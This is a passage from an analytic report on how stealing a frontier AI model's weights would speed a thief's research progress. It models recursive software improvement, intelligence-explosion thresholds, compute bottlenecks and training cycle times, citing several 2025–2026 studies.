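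The Soviet Union kept the central tasks in its rocket program for its own engineers. It got less out of the Germans as a result, but it avoided depending on them, and its own engineers could carry on when the Germans' contribution faded.

### From people to copies

None of these cases clearly shows the burst that the growth model predicts, and none was likely to. A k of 1.03 raises the growth rate of the idea stock by at most 3%, for example from 2% a year to 2.06%, which is too small a change to detect by counting papers. Even the largest influxes that Borjas and Doran studied added only about 10% (Israel) and 17% (Sweden) to the mathematical workforce, weighted by citations. The East German case involves a steady flow of secrets instead of a sudden increase, and nobody has a yearly measure of what the German specialists produced.

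The cases also cannot give a value of β for AI software, because they concern papers, patents and industrial productivity in other fields. Estimates based on software itself are still the better guide to β.

Unlike the émigrés, copies of a model do not need jobs or journal space, but part of what made the émigrés valuable was that they knew different things. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might be able to help before a Soviet visitor told him that colleagues in the Soviet Union had done a lot of work on such problems. A thousand copies of one model share the same training, so each additional copy adds labor but no new background. If they also tend to try the same ideas, they will duplicate each other's work more than a thousand different people would, and λ will be lower than estimates based on human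 researchers suggest.

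## When the stolen researchers improve their own successors

Unlike émigré scientists, copies of a model can also make discoveries that improve the copies themselves. If they find a way to run the model with half the compute, the thief can run twice as many copies on the same chips. The discussion so far has treated the thief's research labor as growing only through staff, chips and theft. If it also grows as the thief's software improves, the same theft has a larger effect, and in some cases the thief never returns to its old rate of progress.

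### Better software as extra labor

Let N be the thief's people and copies, counted at the quality they had on the day of the theft. Suppose the productivity of each rises with the idea stock as A^η, so that effective research labor is S = N A^η. The exponent η (the Greek letter eta) is the percentage rise in research labor from one percent better software. Putting this into the idea production function gives

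dA/dt = δ N^λ A^(1−(β−λη))

The equation is the same as before, with β − λη in place of β. Each improvement still makes the next one harder to find, but it also adds labor to the search, which offsets part of the added difficulty.

The earlier formulas therefore still work. If N grows at rate n, trend growth is λn/(β − λη), and a lasting k-fold step in N eventually raises A by a factor of k^(λ/(β−λη)). The final time advance is still (ln k)/n and growth still returns to trend at the rate λn, because neither expression contains β. The table shows a doubling of labor with λ = 1, β = 0.93 and n = 0.86:

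| η | β − λη | Trend growth | Gain in A after 1 year | Final gain | Final time advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.93 | 2.5-fold a year | 1.6-fold | 2.1-fold | 0.8 years |
| 0.5 | 0.43 | 7.4-fold a year | 2.9-fold | 5.0-fold | 0.8 years |
| 0.8 | 0.13 | 750-fold a year | 33-fold | 207-fold | 0.8 years |

The theft moves the thief forward by 0.8 years in every row. The gain is much larger at η = 0.8 because far more progress happens in those 0.8 years.

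The timing does change if N is constant. If a thief's software was improving 2.5-fold a year before the thief doubled its labor, growth then takes 7 months to return to its old rate when η is 0, 15 months when η is 0.5, and more than four years when η is 0.8.

### What past growth already includes

The bottom row needs some care because nobody has seen software improve 750-fold in a year. Trend software growth, g*, divided by staff growth, n, equals λ/(β − λη), so multiplying labor by k yields a final gain of k^(g*/n) whatever η is. The ratio of past software growth to past staff growth therefore already includes any feedback from those years. For the illustrative thief that ratio is about 1.07, and doubling its labor yields a 2.1-fold gain whether β is 0.93 with no feedback or 1.43 with an η of 0.5.

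Feedback makes the theft more valuable than past data suggest only if the feedback has become stronger since then, or if the theft itself strengthens it. Both are plausible, because people supplied most of the research labor in the years the published estimates cover, and better software does not increase the number of human researchers.

A theft could strengthen the feedback by raising AI's share of the thief's research labor. If AI labor rises in proportion to A, as Ord (2026) assumes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* when A measures how efficiently AI uses compute, then η equals that share. For the thief whose 500 researcher equivalents were half people and half AI, η was 0.5 before the theft. The stolen model raised this thief's AI labor fivefold, which lifts η to 0.83. With λ = 1 and β = 0.93, β − λη falls from 0.43 to about 0.1.

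The theft raises this thief's trend growth, so it has a growth effect as well as a level effect. But AI's share would probably have increased later as the thief's own models improved, so the theft mostly makes the faster growth start sooner. Tasks that only people can do would also keep η below AI's share of the headcount.

### When the loop sustains itself

If λη equals β, the software that research produces adds just enough labor to offset the growing difficulty of research. Growth is then steady when N is constant, as in Romer's model, and a theft that doubles N permanently raises the growth rate. If λη is greater than β, growth speeds up even if the thief adds no people or chips. Growth then has no trend to return to, so the theft can no longer be described as a level effect.

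This acceleration occurs when η times the return to research, λ/β, exceeds 1, so a return above 1 is not enough on its own. The highest published central estimate of the return for software is 1.89, for language models. Without feedback, a thief with that return still gets a burst that fades, although the final gain is large. Its progress accelerates by itself only if η exceeds 0.53. At the estimate for computer chess, 0.83, η would have to exceed 1.2.

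In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate how fast progress could become after full automation. They set η to 1 and average the estimates for three areas of AI research, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of A then takes about 76% as long as the one before, so if the first takes 4.5 months, growth is ten times as fast after about 17 months. With a more plausible λ of 1 and the same return to research, reaching that growth rate takes about 23 months.

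Suppose a thief with fully automated research doubles its labor through theft. With the parameters that Chan and colleagues use, it reaches tenfold growth after about 5 months instead of 17. With λ = 1, it takes 10 months instead of 23. The theft saves about a year in both cases, but during that year the thief's idea stock can become enormously larger than it would otherwise have been. Chan and colleagues add that physical limits on computing must eventually end the acceleration, though nobody knows how far away those limits are.

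Even if the thief uses the stolen model to build better ones, the theft advances its progress by at most L years, where L is the wait for an equally good model. This assumes that the later model would have been just as good a starting point. The thief starts with no more ideas, staff or chips than it would have had L years later, so it cannot make faster progress from there. But once growth is ten times as fast, a six-month advance corresponds to about a 100-fold increase in A instead of a 1.6-fold increase.

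The same arithmetic is bad for a thief that is behind the developer. Ord warns that self-improvement would widen the capability gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind. If the two have equal labor and keep their ideas private, the rival stays the same number of months behind, but more progress happens in each month.

### The strength of the loop in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues measure the loop in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They use a return to research of 1 and 6.5 ECI points for each log point of software efficiency. With these values, the loop sustains itself if each ECI point raises research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if the newer model made its research more than about 15% more productive than the older one did.

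Their estimate of the actual figure is 9%, which follows from the fourfold productivity gain in the poll of Anthropic staff. Multiplying 9% by 6.5 gives an η of about 0.56. With λ and β both equal to 1, a theft that doubles research labor would then raise A about 4.9-fold in the long run, compared with twofold without feedback. If the staff overestimated and the true gain over the same range of models was twofold, η would be 0.28 and the long-run gain 2.6-fold.

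The 9% is an average over 16 ECI points, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point is increasing. If the effect had risen in a straight line from zero, it would be about 17% for the latest point, which is above the threshold. Under the same assumption, a twofold gain over the range would put it at about 9%. The average therefore doesn't rule out that the loop was already self-sustaining by the time of the poll, but the poll is weak evidence that it was.

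In the formula Cunningham and colleagues use for AI labor, an ECI point can add 15% to research effort only if at least half of research spending goes to running AI researchers. They assume a much smaller share, which suggests the loop is well short of the threshold.

Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses the task model described earlier to derive two conditions for self-sustaining acceleration. The amount of AI labor that a fixed set of chips supplies must grow fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of research, and the share of tasks that only people can do must shrink fast enough. If only the first condition holds, the tasks left to people eventually limit the pace of research. If only the second holds, the thief spreads the same amount of AI labor over more tasks.

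Each condition requires a return above 1. The central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency (95% range 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (0.60 to 8.22). Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from the ranges in the published evidence, and both conditions held in 49% of them. In another 37%, only the efficiency condition failed. He says the 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose and on data from a period when AI did little of the research.

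The results depend mostly on how fast AI is becoming cheaper to run at a given level of performance. In the fifth of draws where efficiency improved most slowly, none met both conditions, compared with 85% in the fifth where it improved fastest.

### Why the two assessments differ

Both assessments put the return to research close to 1, so they differ mainly in η. Cunningham and colleagues estimate an η of about 0.56 by looking at how much improvements in models help research now, while people and experiments still account for most of it. Tadepalli considers the long run, assuming that efficiency and capability keep improving at their recent rates. AI labor would then become so abundant that human labor would hardly limit progress, and research capacity would rise in proportion to the efficiency of AI, giving an η of 1. The loop can therefore be too weak to sustain itself today but become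 strong enough later.

The estimate of the current loop is more relevant to a theft in the near future, and it supports a larger one-time boost rather than runaway growth. Tadepalli's result matters more if the thief can keep improving the stolen model for years, or steals a model that can do nearly all research.

Returns slightly above or below the threshold also have little effect on growth at first. If the numbers of people and chips stay fixed, λ = 1 and software initially improves 2.5-fold a year, an efficiency return of 1.07 would raise the growth rate by about 15% in two years and double it in about eight. A return of 0.99, the median for the lower of Tadepalli's two returns, would reduce the growth rate by about 2% in two years. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* likewise notes that when an economy is close to the threshold, the acceleration may take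 decades to show up in output.

Links to the rest of the economy could strengthen the loop. A better model can earn money for more chips or help to design them, and neither calibration includes these links. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates full automation of software research together with 5% automation in other sectors. In the simulation, growth becomes infinite within six years. After a theft, a government with its own chip industry could use some of these links, but a small laboratory could not.

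### Compute and time

Neither calibration fully accounts for a shortage of compute for experiments and training. Tadepalli includes only the compute that runs AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues include experiments as part of research effort, but their calibration does not show how quickly a shortage of experiments would weaken the loop.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. When they count all research compute, they estimate an elasticity of substitution between compute and labor of 2.58, which means labor can readily replace compute. When they count experiments at the scale of the largest models, the elasticity is about zero, which means extra labor is useless without more compute. Chan and colleagues conclude that software alone cannot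 produce an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. It is unclear whether experiments have to grow that much, because researchers can sometimes predict from small experiments what will work at a large scale.

A thief with few chips faces this problem sooner than the developer, because many past discoveries help mainly in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with the formula C = min(A, T) · T, where C is capability, A is the level of the algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms raise capability only until A reaches T. After that, η is zero for a thief who cannot buy more chips, and the burst fades as it would without feedback. They also suggest that researchers with little compute have more reason to look for algorithms that work well in small training runs, which could get around this limit.

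Training also takes time that extra researchers can't eliminate. Suppose each new model takes the thief three months of research followed by three months of training. Doubling the research labor, with λ = 1, cuts the research to six weeks and the whole cycle from six months to four and a half. Even unlimited labor could only halve the cycle, to three months. The thief could get some improvements sooner by training the stolen model further or making it cheaper to run.

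Ord shows that a minimum cycle time also rules out infinite growth in finite time, however much each generation improves on the last. Growth can still be faster than exponential, so the gain from a theft could be large. But in the first months, before the thief can put a successor to work, most of the effect must come from the stolen model itself.

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) adds that the number of researchers who can usefully work at once depends on the tools for dividing and combining their work. If these tools improve as fast as AI labor grows, the usual model holds. If they improve more slowly, the explosion takes longer. If they improve too slowly, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely. He expects AI researchers to be easier to coordinate than people, since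 new copies can start with the same knowledge and share their records.

However, the software that coordinates a team of AI agents is separate from the model's weights. A thief with only the weights would have to write its own, and until that software worked well, much of the stolen labor could go into repeating the same experiments.
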